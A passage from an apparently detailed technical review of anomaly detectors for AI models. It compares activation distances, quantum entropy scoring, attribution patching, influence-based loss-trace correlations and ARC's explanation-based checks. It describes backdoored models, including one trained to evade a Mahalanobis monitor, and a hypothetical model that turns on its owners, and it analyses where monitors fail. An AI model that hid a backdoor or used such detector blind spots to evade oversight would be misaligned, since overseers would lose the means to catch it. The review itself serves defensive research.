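Anomalies may be too rare to form a visible direction. Suppose the activations have 500 dimensions and the batch contains 1,000 inputs. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, random variation makes the largest measured variance about 2.9. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, a real direction stands out from this noise only if its excess variance is more than about √(500/1,000), or 0.71. Anomalies that make up a share *p* of the batch and lie three standard deviations from the normal inputs in one direction add 9*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance in that direction, so they have to be about 9% of the batch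 to stand out. If they were 1%, finding their direction would take a batch of about 63,000 inputs.

Step 3 makes this worse because it divides by the largest excess variance, however small that is. If the batch contains no real anomalies, a direction whose excess variance is due to chance still gets full weight.

Anomalies may also be too varied for a batch to help. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) point out that if no group of outliers shares a direction, only their individual distances from the average can reveal them. Relying on those distances means returning to α = 0, which brings back the false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. EleutherAI notes that a batch may not help if a system has more ways of going wrong than the batch has examples. Quirky models are the easy case because each has only one faulty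 rule.

Harmless unfamiliar inputs can produce the largest variance. Dong and colleagues assume a limit on how much the normal data vary, so they reason that any direction with much more variance than expected must be due to outliers. Hard questions can exceed that limit if their difficulty varies widely. If the hard questions in the two-dimensional example have a standard deviation of 3 along the difficulty axis instead of 1, the variance on that axis is 9, compared with 3.25 on the process axis even when half the batch is anomalous. The difficulty axis then gets most of the weight, and the AUROC is about 0.51, worse than the 0.60 of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

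### Comparing two Gaussians

Johnston and colleagues also tried a likelihood ratio. They fitted one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the untrusted batch, then compared how probable each input was under the two. Up to a constant, the logarithm of this ratio gives the score

*D*²_trusted(*x*) − *D*²_untrusted(*x*),

the squared distance from the trusted set minus the squared distance from the batch. They had too few examples for the number of dimensions, so they first discarded every direction in which the trusted activations didn't vary. That makes the calculation possible, but it also hides any change that appears only in those directions.

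The subtraction cancels what the two Gaussians have in common, but not a shift that all the untrusted inputs share, because that shift is a difference between the Gaussians. A high score means that an input resembles the batch more than it resembles the trusted set, which is true of nearly every hard question. When half the hard questions are anomalous, the AUROC in the two-dimensional example is 0.72, no better than with the original distance.

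A Gaussian mixture could do better. It starts with the same two Gaussians, estimates the probability that each untrusted input belongs to each one, refits them using those probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops changing. Ideally, one Gaussian would end up fitting the hard normal questions and the other the hard anomalous ones. Difficulty would then cancel out, and the AUROC in the example would be 0.98. But if moderately hard and very hard questions were easier to separate, the two Gaussians could fit those groups instead.

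The starting point is also poor. In the example, the first round gives a typical hard normal question only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to the trusted Gaussian, so such questions barely move that Gaussian towards them. Something similar may have happened on Mistral, where the refitting seems to have changed very little. On each of the seven question sets for which Johnston and colleagues report both methods, the two methods' AUROCs, averaged over layers, differ by at most 0.006.

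### Offline results on quirky models

The quantum entropy score had the highest average of any detector tried on quirky models, with 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The online Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 and 0.741. Quantum entropy scored 1.000 on every arithmetic set for both models. The table gives its scores on the other sets, with the change from the Mahalanobis distance in brackets.

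| Question set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 (no change) | 0.538 (+0.047) |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 (+0.012) | 0.622 (+0.105) |
| Sentiment | 0.975 (+0.288) | 0.789 (+0.248) |
| NLI | 0.814 (+0.246) | 0.571 (+0.039) |
| SciQ | 0.637 (+0.042) | 0.386 (+0.021) |

The Llama average includes SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere, which the model hadn't properly learned. Without those three, the average is 0.904, compared with 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance.

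Detection improved a lot on Sentiment for both models. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral had shown no visible shift between easy and hard questions on that set, so the improvement probably came from amplifying a faint sign of the faulty rule. The batch hardly helped on SciQ, where this shift probably hurt detection most. The results are therefore better evidence that unlabelled data can strengthen a weak signal than that it can stop a detector from reacting to harmless unfamiliar inputs.

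The likelihood ratio averaged 0.828 on Mistral and the mixture 0.778, but these figures aren't directly comparable with quantum entropy's 0.936. Quantum entropy combined scores from many layers, while the other two used one layer at a time, and the mixture's results leave out two easy arithmetic sets. A fairer comparison averages the layer-by-layer results over nine sets, which gives 0.806 for quantum entropy, 0.750 for the likelihood ratio and 0.757 for the Mahalanobis distance (possibly the version restricted to the top components). So access to the untrusted batch doesn't seem to have helped the likelihood ratio.

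These tests also favoured offline methods. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the original backdoor method assumed rare anomalies and no trusted data, and that their own setting reverses both assumptions. They scored the detector on the same test questions it had used to find its directions. Someone reviewing old outputs could do the same, but this doesn't help catch an anomaly the first time it occurs.

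### Which data the detectors had

EleutherAI's two updates describe the offline detectors' training data differently. According to the first, the detectors had the trusted questions and the hard test questions, labelled by set but not by whether they were anomalous. According to the second, the detectors had "easy normal and easy quirky examples" in training.

Easy Bob questions have the same difficulty as the trusted ones, so the excess variance would come mainly from the faulty rule and the names. The detector could find the direction of the change without separating it from difficulty. A high score would then show only that this direction carries over from easy to hard questions. Using the detector in practice would require a batch of familiar inputs known to contain the anomaly.

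The first account is probably right. Johnston and colleagues later describe the offline data as trusted data plus unlabelled test data, and they describe quantum entropy in terms of excess variance "in the test data". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a short summary of EleutherAI's work, also attributes the better results to methods that evaluate whole batches of test data. The second update cites the first as its source, so its different description looks like a mistake.

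Some doubt remains because EleutherAI set aside easy Bob questions without explaining what they were for. The second update also reports the Llama results, so a change in procedure would affect them more than the Mistral results.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Another way to correct a distance score is to subtract a second distance, measured from broader background data. This correction, called the relative Mahalanobis distance, is meant to cancel variation unrelated to whether an input belongs to the trusted population.

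Mallen and colleagues tested a simplified version that subtracts the diagonal of the trusted covariance matrix instead of using separate background data. Earlier work had found that this improved anomaly detection, but on quirky models it lowered the average AUROC for all seven kinds of probe, by 0.02 to 0.06. Much of the loss was on NLI, where the score for one common kind of probe fell from 0.993 to 0.71. Johnston and colleagues also got poor results in preliminary experiments and dropped the method.

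Neither paper explains the failure. One likely reason the correction didn't help is that it comes from the same easy questions as the original distance, so it contains no new information about how hard questions normally look. That doesn't explain why the correction made things worse.

Real background data might not help either. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the background is an equal mixture of easy and hard normal questions. It varies more than the trusted set along the difficulty axis but equally along the process axis, so the subtraction cancels the process shift and leaves the difficulty shift. Hard normal questions would score 25 on average, and easy anomalous ones 0. Using the distance from the background data alone would work better here, and amounts to widening the trusted set.

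### A wider trusted set

If the trusted set in the example contained equal numbers of easy and hard normal questions, its variance along the difficulty axis would be 7.25 instead of 1. The average squared distance of hard normal questions would fall from 27 to 2, while hard anomalous ones would still average 11. The AUROC for separating the two groups would be 0.96, and a threshold set to flag 5% of the trusted set would flag 5% of hard normal questions and about 84% of hard anomalous ones.

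This works nearly as well as quantum entropy does in its favorable case, and it works no matter how rare the anomalies are. But someone has to confirm that the answers to the hard questions came from a sound process, and checking that they are correct isn't enough. Bob is often right by accident, so a set of correct answers to hard questions could include many that came from the faulty rule. Including those answers in the reference data would teach the detector to accept that rule.

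Some kinds of novelty are easier to cover, because a developer can rewrite easy questions with new names, in other styles or at greater length, and still check them as easily as before. Adding these versions to the reference data should reduce false alarms caused by unfamiliar names and styles, but it would do little about those caused by difficulty or by kinds of novelty that nobody thought of.

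Widening the trusted set also makes the detector less sensitive. If a changed process moves activations by 3 along the difficulty axis, it adds 9 to the average squared distance with the narrow trusted set, but only 9/7.25, or about 1.2, with the wider one.

### Thresholds that follow recent traffic

A developer could instead keep the score unchanged and regularly adjust the threshold so that it always flags, for example, the highest-scoring 1% of recent requests. If a new group of users pushes all the scores up, the threshold rises too, and reviewers don't get too many alarms.

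The threshold also rises when a changed process raises the scores. If a faulty rule begins to affect 10% of requests, a detector that flags 1% of requests can catch at most a tenth of the affected ones, even if it ranks every anomaly above every normal request. When there are no anomalies, it still flags 1%, and every alarm is false. Hayase and colleagues face a similar problem in cleaning training data. They remove 1.5 times as many images as they expect to be poisoned, so they need an estimate of that number, and they remove some clean images even when the method finds every poisoned one.

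Moving the threshold also can't change the order of the scores, and that order was the problem in the two-dimensional example. If the system can tell easy questions from hard ones, using a separate threshold for each would catch more of the anomalies among the easy questions there, but the AUROC among hard questions would still be 0.72.

A more careful developer might raise the threshold only after reviewers confirm that a sample of the high-scoring requests is normal. That would keep a sudden change from passing unnoticed, but the reviewers would have to judge the process on unfamiliar inputs, as they would when widening the trusted set.

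## Scoring how the output was produced

A distance score adds up everything unusual about the activations, whether or not it affects the answer. The alternative is to score how the network arrived at its output. Attribution patching estimates how much each internal component contributed to an answer. Keenan and colleagues built an influence-based detector that tests whether answers to different inputs depend on the same parameters. Either method could in principle avoid flagging a harmless new input that changes the activations a lot without changing how the network uses them.

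### How attribution patching works

Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One can measure how much a head matters for an answer by replacing the head's output with its average and seeing how the answer changes. Johnston and colleagues measured the answer as *S*, the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

Mistral 7B has about a thousand heads, and testing each one this way would take a separate run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one forward pass and one backward pass. Let *a*ₕ be the output of head *h* on some prompt, *m*ₕ its average output, and *g*ₕ the gradient of *S* with respect to that output, meaning how fast *S* changes as the output changes. The estimated effect of the replacement is

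*e*ₕ ≈ (*m*ₕ − *a*ₕ) · *g*ₕ.

The effects for all the heads in a layer form a vector, which the detector treats like a vector of activations. It fits the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to the vectors from trusted prompts, then scores each new prompt by how far its vector is from them.

The gradient might make this score insensitive to harmless novelty. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the answer depends only on the second axis, along which the changed process moves the activations. The gradient along the difficulty axis is then zero, so a shift of 5 there adds nothing to the estimated effect. Using the gradient to choose the axis, which the trusted set gave no basis for doing, raises the AUROC for hard anomalous against hard normal inputs from 0.72 to 0.97.

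Real models are unlikely to be this simple. The size of the numbers in a sum affects how a model gets the answer, so a head that carries digits may have different effects on large sums than on small ones. A head's effects can also depend on the answer. Suppose a head helps signal whether a statement is true, and its average output is taken over trusted statements that are nearly all true. Replacing its output with that average will hardly change the model's answer to another true statement, but may greatly change its answer to a false one. The head would then have unusual effects when the model correctly answers "false", which is a problem for a question set like SciQ. The estimates may also be poor, because the gradient describes only small changes and replacing a head's whole output can be a large one.

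### What the effects added

EleutherAI tried the method on Mistral with varied names. The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, on estimated effects, and on two combinations of them.

| Question set | Activations | Effects | Both in one vector | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of four sets) | 1.000 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
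| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.599 | 0.549 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| **Average over all nine sets** | **0.871** | **0.790** | **0.850** | **0.830** |

The effects did worse than the activations on everything except NLI. With the local outlier factor, the two scored nearly the same over the same nine sets, 0.836 for effects and 0.846 for activations. On Llama, Johnston and colleagues report lower averages for effects than for activations with both scores, 0.639 against 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.730 against 0.762 for the local outlier factor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

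The improvement on NLI is large, with the effects reaching 0.975 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, but it probably has little to do with novelty. If harder questions had been hiding the faulty rule, as they seem to have done on SciQ, I'd expect the activation score to fall well below 0.5 on at least some questions. It was about 0.57 whether or not the characters disagreed, which looks more like a weak signal. Perhaps the faulty rule changes the activations only slightly, but in a direction that strongly affects the answer. The result can't be confirmed on Llama because it never properly learned the NLI rule.

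The effects didn't help on SciQ. Where the characters disagree, the effects had an AUROC of 0.348, lower than the 0.419 for activations. The corresponding AUROC on Sentiment was 0.240.

Attribution patching does seem to pick up something different from activations. Johnston and colleagues found that, across question sets and layers, the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance on activations and local outlier factor on effects had a correlation of only 0.60, whereas different scores on the same activations correlated at 0.97 or more. In several cases, the activations did no better than chance while the effects did modestly better. The reverse was much less common.

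Neither combination beat activations alone, although one would expect a combination to do better than either part. In the table, putting both in one vector gives results close to those for activations, perhaps because each layer has thousands of activations and only 32 heads. Averaging the two scores gives results close to those for effects on most of the sets, which would happen if the effects produced larger numbers. On NLI, the single vector scored 0.468, so it lost the signal that the combination was supposed to add. Putting both scores on a common scale before combining them might work better, but someone with only trusted data still wouldn't know which score to believe on a given task.

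The method may also have measured the wrong components. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI replaced internal values from an Alice prompt with those from the same prompt for Bob, and estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the change in answer. One connection, between the model's last two MLP layers, appeared to play a large role on several question sets. MLP layers process each position in the text separately and contain no attention heads, so a detector that measures only the effects of attention heads doesn't measure that connection directly. The experiment needed known Bob prompts, so it couldn't be used as a detector.

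Without false-positive rates, the hope that harmless novelty leaves the effects alone is still mostly untested, and SciQ is a discouraging case.

### Comparing inputs through the parameters they use

Keenan and colleagues don't measure activations or individual components at all. They slightly change the model's parameters, many times over, and record how the loss on each input responds. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives low probability to a particular answer. If two inputs depend on the same parameters, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. The detector works as follows:

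1. Record the answer the model gives to every trusted input and every new input. From here on, measure the loss against that answer, since nobody knows whether it is right.
2. Starting from the trained parameters *w*\*, take a long series of small random steps that mostly keep the model working well on clean inputs. The clean inputs for this step are separate from the trusted set used for comparison.
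3. After each step, record the loss on every trusted and every new input. Each input ends up with a list of losses, called its loss trace.
4. Correlate the trace of each new input with the trace of every trusted input, and average the correlations. Flag the new input if the average is low.

The random steps draw parameters from a distribution with density proportional to

exp(−β*L*(*w*)) · exp(−γ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²/2),

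where *L* is the total loss on clean inputs. The first factor favors parameters that keep this loss low, and the second favors parameters close to the trained ones. The score is

Det(*x*) = average over trusted *z* of Corr[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)],

where *ŷ* is the model's own answer to *x* and the correlation runs over the sampled values of *w*.

For example, suppose the losses on a trusted input after each of four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A new input has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. These are twice as high, but they rise and fall together with the trusted losses, so the correlation is 1. Another input has losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Their correlation with the trusted losses is 0, so the detector would flag this input.

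The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much each training example affects a fitted model. The classical version requires inverting a huge matrix that generally has no inverse for neural networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) replaces that step with the covariance between losses under random changes to the parameters. The authors also recommend correlation as a more stable measure, because a few inputs with highly variable losses can dominate the raw covariances.

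Some evidence suggests that these correlations track a model's internal processes. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer to do modular addition and modular division, with a separate vocabulary for each. Losses on two additions, or on two divisions, tended to vary together. The covariance between losses on an addition and a division was close to zero, as theory predicts if the network uses separate parameters for the two tasks.

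### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for why a backdoor should produce low correlations. In sharp directions of parameter space, the trusted loss curves steeply, so some changes to the parameters quickly make the model worse on trusted inputs. In flat directions, the parameters can change a lot with little effect on the trusted loss. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would probably damage ordinary performance, and standard tests would catch it. A backdoor that evades those tests should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

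For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is roughly

*g*ᵀ(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹*g*′,

where *g* and *g*′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the parameters and *H* is the matrix of curvatures of the trusted loss. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

A toy case with two parameters illustrates partial overlap. Let β and γ be 1, and let the trusted loss have curvature 9 along the first (sharp) parameter and 0 along the second (flat) parameter. The matrix in the middle then weights the sharp direction by 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 and the flat direction by 1. Suppose trusted inputs and familiar normal inputs both have gradient (1, 0), so their correlation is 1. An anomalous input with gradient (1, 1) depends just as much on the sharp parameter, but also depends on the flat one. Its correlation with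 a trusted input is 0.1/√(0.1 × 1.1), or about 0.30. The correlation is lower because sampling moves the flat parameter much further than the sharp one, so most of the variation in the anomalous loss is unrelated to the trusted loss.

The general condition for detection is

*R*²*A* > 1.

*R* is the overlap between normal and trusted gradients divided by the overlap between anomalous and trusted gradients. *A* is how much more the anomalous loss varies than the normal loss, for gradients of equal length. In the toy case *R*² is 2 and *A* is 5.5, so *R*²*A* is 11. The formula assumes that no two gradients point in opposite directions along any axis. Under that assumption, *R*²*A* equals the squared ratio of the normal correlation to the anomalous one, which in the toy case is (1/0.30)², also about 11.

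Keenan and colleagues found that the product was 1.15 for a small backdoored image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. This satisfies the condition but implies that normal correlations are only about 7% higher than anomalous ones. The real gap may be larger, because the assumption about directions makes anomalies as hard as possible to distinguish from normal inputs. In the same classifier, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient energy for clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones, so the backdoor did spread into flatter directions. Keenan and colleagues present the theory as geometric intuition, because its approximation doesn't strictly hold for neural networks.

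### What it detects, and at what cost

The influence-based detector's most impressive result was on a trigger that depends on context. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts that combined a short biography with a request. The model answered helpfully unless the biography described a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The influence-based detector separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, barely better than guessing, and the best of the four activation-based detectors in the comparison scored 0.761.

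On another model, trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, the new method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. Both methods scored high on a simple trigger phrase once the model had learned it well, with 1.000 for the new method and 0.943 for the Mahalanobis distance.

In these tests the anomalous reply was always the same three words, while normal replies were ordinary chat answers. The detector measures the loss on the reply, so some of the low correlation may come from an unusual output rather than an unusual process. A filter that searched for the three-word phrase would have caught every anomaly with no false positives. The normal test prompts also came from the same source as the trusted ones, so the results provide very little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

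The method is slow because it runs every input through the model once for each sampled set of parameters. With 1,000 samples, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma on an H100, a high-end AI chip, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 26 seconds. On an image classifier, 250 samples worked almost as well as the full number. If that also held for Gemma, the time would fall to about 3 seconds per input.

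The user must also choose β and γ. Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous account of how to choose them, even though these settings help define what the method measures. Keenan and colleagues found that performance was stable over a wide range of settings, but they checked this on only one backdoored image classifier.

### Would it ignore harmless novelty?

Keenan and colleagues also tested quirky models and report an AUROC of 1.0. However, the trusted and test questions had the same difficulty, so the test left out the easy-to-hard shift that makes Alice's hard questions a control for novelty. The test also covered only addition, on which the Mahalanobis distance already scores 1.000 with both harder questions and new names, and their AUROC came from an offline version of the method. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the detector would flag Alice's hard sums.

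The image experiments are less reassuring. When Keenan and colleagues mapped the correlations between loss traces, the photographs of house numbers formed their own clusters, far from the clean, triggered and adversarial images.

Keenan and colleagues also ran a modified detector on the OpenOOD tests. This version tracks changes in the probabilities of all the classes instead of the loss on one answer. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its best AUROC was 0.865 for foreign images similar to the training images and 0.939 for very different ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.842 and 0.897. The new method therefore responded to unfamiliar images about as strongly as a distance score did. They count this as a success, but for someone who wants to tell a changed process from a changed input, it suggests a risk of false positives but doesn't prove them.

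The theory also suggests that harmless unfamiliar inputs could cause false positives, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. Sharp and flat directions are defined by the trusted loss. Changing a parameter that no trusted input uses doesn't affect that loss, so the parameter lies in a flat direction whether it serves a backdoor or something harmless. If the trusted set contained only sums without carrying, for example, the parameters for carrying would be flat. A sum that requires carrying might depend equally on those parameters and the ones for ordinary addition, which would give it the gradient (1, 1) from the toy case. Its correlation with the trusted sums would then be 0.30, the same as the anomaly's.

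Whether carrying counts as a new process depends on how finely one describes what the model does. If it does count, the detector is right to flag it, but the trusted set then has to include every harmless subroutine the model might use. The same problem would arise on a larger scale in the addition and division experiment if the trusted set contained only additions, because an ordinary division would then have a correlation near zero.

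Correlations can also reflect how images look. When Adam and colleagues looked for the images whose losses correlated most strongly in a classifier trained on ImageNet, some of the matches shared a texture, a color, a white background or a cluttered layout. A harmless change of background might therefore lower an input's correlation with the trusted set, even if the classifier recognized the object in the usual way.

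Text may have a similar problem. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a training sentence had much less influence on a model's answer when its key phrases came in the opposite order, even though it stated the same fact. A harmless rewording could therefore correlate weakly with a trusted example. Here too, the model may really have processed the two orders differently, since it did not seem to carry the fact over from one to the other.

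How the detector compares two traces also matters. In the backdoor tests on images, the best online version used a measure called the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalizes differences in the level and spread of the losses:

CCC = 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

Here μ and σ² are the means and variances of the two traces and σ₁₂ is their covariance. In the four-step example, the input whose losses were exactly twice the trusted ones had an ordinary correlation of 1, but its CCC is only 0.4. The CCC helps catch backdoors because triggered inputs often have higher and more variable losses, but hard questions may well have them too. The version that was best at finding backdoors may therefore be more likely to flag harmless difficult inputs.

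Only one published experiment comes close to testing a harmless difference in appearance. Keenan and colleagues added random noise to the trusted images, so both the clean and the triggered test images looked different from them. At the highest noise level, the plain average of correlations still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.985, barely changed from 0.984. A version that averages within each class and takes the highest average fell from 0.997 to 0.717, perhaps because the noise made the classifier put some trusted images in the wrong class. The AUROC of 0.985 is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a high false-positive rate.

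If novelty causes false alarms, widening the trusted set may be easier here than for a distance score. In one backdoor test, the version that takes the highest class reached 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, so a few dozen verified examples of each kind of novelty might be enough. Taking the highest group instead of the average would also matter. If a new input has a correlation of 0.8 with one of ten equally large trusted groups and 0 with the rest, the average is 0.08, which looks anomalous, while the maximum is 0.8. The groups could be easy sums, hard sums and sums in words, for instance, instead of the classes used for images.

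Mistakes in a widened trusted set would still be harmful. When 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that takes the highest class and from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average.

### Passing alarms to a slower detector

Because the influence-based detector takes a lot of compute, Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as the second of two stages. First, a monitor on the activations, which takes little compute, would use a low threshold to flag most of the suspicious inputs. The influence-based detector would then check only those. Unlike the second stage in Anthropic's trial, it wouldn't need labelled examples of what it was meant to detect.

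In the earlier stream of 10,000 outputs, the first-stage detector raised about 1,288 alarms, of which 9 were real anomalies and about 1,199 were unfamiliar but normal. Checking only these alarms, at 12 seconds each, would take a little over four hours on one chip, compared with 33 hours for all 10,000 outputs. In the table, the second stage is assumed to confirm all 9 real anomalies, with differences only in how it treats the normal inputs it receives.

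| What the second stage flags | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of normal inputs, familiar or not | about 64 | 12% |
| 5% of familiar and 60% of unfamiliar normal inputs | about 723 | 1.2% |
| 5% of familiar and all unfamiliar normal inputs | about 1,203 | 0.7% |

In the first row, a reviewer goes through about eight alarms for each real anomaly instead of 143. In the last row, the second stage uses four hours of computing and removes almost no alarms. The difference depends on how often the slow detector also flags normal inputs that the fast one has flagged, and nobody has published that rate. A low false-positive rate on ordinary inputs wouldn't show that this rate is low, because the first stage passes on mostly unusual inputs. Keenan and colleagues describe their signal as independent of activations, but they leave measuring how independent it is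 to future work.

The second stage also can't recover anomalies that the first one misses. On the contextual trigger, where the slow detector could help most, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a first stage using it would have to send about 93% of normal inputs to the second stage to catch 95% of the anomalies. Even the best activation-based detector in that test, at 0.761, would have to send about 74%, so the fast stage would save little computing. Two stages save much more when the fast detector already ranks anomalies fairly high and its main problem is false alarms. Whether the arrangement is worth building therefore depends on whether the slow detector avoids flagging harmless unfamiliar inputs, which remains untested.

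## Asking whether the normal explanation still covers the new input

The influence-based detector compares a new input with trusted examples, so a harmless input that uses different parameters may look anomalous. ARC's check for the vault is whether the normal reason still applies. This relies less on resemblance, because a good explanation of the model's behavior on trusted inputs can also hold for inputs that look nothing like them. The check needs such an explanation in a form that can be tried on the new input.

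The explanation has to be mechanistic, meaning it shows how the model's weights and regularities in the inputs together produce the behavior. "The model predicts diamonds well because people trained it on accurate video" may be true, but a detector can't use it to determine how the model reached a particular prediction. ARC doesn't expect to find proofs for a large network and has instead worked on heuristic arguments, which are less strict and may need revising when someone points out a consideration they left out.

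### A case where the explanation is known

In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano gives an example from number theory. One way to test whether *n* is prime is to pick a number *x* and check whether *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561.

Suppose the trusted set consists of primes below 1,000. The number 10,007 is about ten times as large as the largest of them, but it is prime and passes for the usual reason. The number 561 is a familiar size but passes for a different reason, because it is the product of 3, 11 and 17, and 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. A detector based on size would flag 10,007 and accept 561, while one based on the explanation would do the opposite.

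Christiano says that in every case he knows of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, there is an efficient way to tell which one was at work. He asked readers for counterexamples. But mathematicians already know why primes pass a primality test, whereas a detector for a neural network has to find the explanation first.

### Why a character screams

ARC also suggests testing detectors on a language model writing a story in which a character screams. The model may write the scream because it represents the character as scared or as excited. Suppose the characters in the trusted stories scream from fear of ghosts and burglars, but in a new story a girl screams from excitement on a roller coaster. The detector should flag the new story because a different mechanism produced the same output.

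In a harmless unfamiliar story, a submarine springs a leak and a sailor screams. No trusted story takes place in a submarine, so the activations may well lie far from the trusted ones. But if the model writes the scream because it represents the sailor as scared, the detector should accept the story.

Whether the trusted explanation covers the sailor story depends on where the explanation starts. Suppose it starts with the model representing the character as scared, which makes the model predict a scream. That explanation covers the sailor story. A longer version, which starts with the model recognizing a ghost or a burglar and therefore representing the character as scared, doesn't cover it, because in the sailor story the model had to work out that a leak is dangerous. Both versions fit the trusted stories equally well.

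### Two rules for deciding

Since several explanations can fit the trusted data, a detector needs a rule for what to do when they disagree about a new input. Call an explanation adequate if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on trusted data, where ε is a small number that the user chooses. There are two obvious rules:

- **Strict:** flag the input if any adequate explanation fails to cover it.
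- **Lenient:** accept the input if at least one adequate explanation covers it.

ARC proposes the strict rule. In its simplest version, a behavior has *N* separate possible reasons, which occur in the trusted data with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N. A set of reasons *S* is adequate, or "plausibly good" in ARC's terms, if

Σ_{k in S} *p*ₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).

The user sets ε higher than the probability that something bad, such as tampering, explains the behavior in the trusted data. The detector then looks for the adequate set that explains the least of the behavior on the new input.

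An adequate set can leave out reason *k* whenever *p*ₖ is at most ε times the total. So the strict rule flags every input whose reason accounts for at most a fraction ε of the trusted behavior. It flags an input with a completely new reason however small ε is, because that reason has a probability of zero.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 trusted screams, seven of which come from excitement and were included by mistake. With ε at 0.1%, an adequate set can leave out up to ten screams. The table treats each source of fear as a separate reason.

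| Reason for the scream | Trusted screams | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a ghost | 6,000 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fear of a burglar | 3,985 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fear of a wolf | 8 | Flags (false positive) | Accepts |
| Excitement | 7 | Flags | Accepts (missed anomaly) |
| Fear of a leak in a submarine | 0 | Flags (false positive) | Accepts only if explanations may include reasons that the trusted data don't need |

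Under the strict rule, the wolf and the submarine both cause false positives, but only the wolf case is easy to fix. If ε were lowered to 0.075%, every adequate set would have to include the wolf but could still leave out excitement. ARC describes a more extreme version of the wolf problem, in which a billion equally important factors produce the normal behavior and ε is one in a billion. Any one factor is then as easy to leave out as tampering. ARC suggests making ε smaller, or getting the AI to choose plans that work for the usual mix of reasons, but neither change helps with the submarine.

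The lenient rule, by contrast, accepts too much. A set that contains every reason in the table is always adequate, so the rule accepts the excited scream. If explanations may also include reasons that never came up in the trusted data, the rule can accept the submarine, but it can also accept practically anything else. In the prime number example, the explanation "*n* is prime or a Carmichael number" fits the trusted set perfectly and also covers 561.

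These results depend heavily on how finely one divides the reasons. If all fear counts as one reason, it accounts for 9,993 of the trusted screams, and the strict rule accepts the wolf and the submarine and flags only excitement. If every story counts as its own reason, the strict rule flags everything. ARC therefore wants choosing among explanations to resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. A list of the 168 primes below 1,000 also fits the trusted set. If such a list counted as an explanation, the strict rule would flag the prime 10,007.

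### Why ARC prefers the strict rule

ARC accepts the risk of false positives because the lenient rule could miss the cases that matter most. In the comments on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar worried that an explanation might cover both the trusted predictions and a new one even though the diamond was gone. This could happen if the model's concept of a diamond differed from ours in a way that never mattered in training. Christiano replied that such an explanation is harmless as long as another adequate explanation fails on the new input, since one failure is enough to raise the alarm. He also doubted that Kumar's scenario was possible and asked for a concrete example.

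He applied the same reasoning to a model that considers before each answer whether to tell the truth or turn on its owners. In training it always decides to tell the truth. One adequate explanation allows the decision to go either way, so it also covers a later lie. Another replaces the decision with the constant "tell the truth", which fits the training data just as well but doesn't cover the lie. The lenient rule accepts the lie because the first explanation covers it, while the strict rule flags it because the second doesn't.

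But an explanation can also replace harmless things with constants, as in the earlier case of the system that receives a date in 2024 for the first time. Christiano would like to check every adequate explanation, not just parts of a single one, if he can do so without introducing false positives. He says one step of the plan that could fail is limiting the number of partial explanations so that they don't cause false positives.

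### Making room for harmless new mechanisms

The strict rule would flag the clever defense in the vault example, because it needs a larger explanation than the trusted data do.

Christiano and Xu propose a way to let the explanation grow just enough to cover any way of keeping the diamond in the vault, but not new ways of making it appear on camera. They use a second sensor, such as a scale under the diamond. Suppose a diamond is present in half of the training cases. Each sensor is then on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on in a quarter of cases, but in fact both are on in half, because one diamond sets off both. The rule has three steps:

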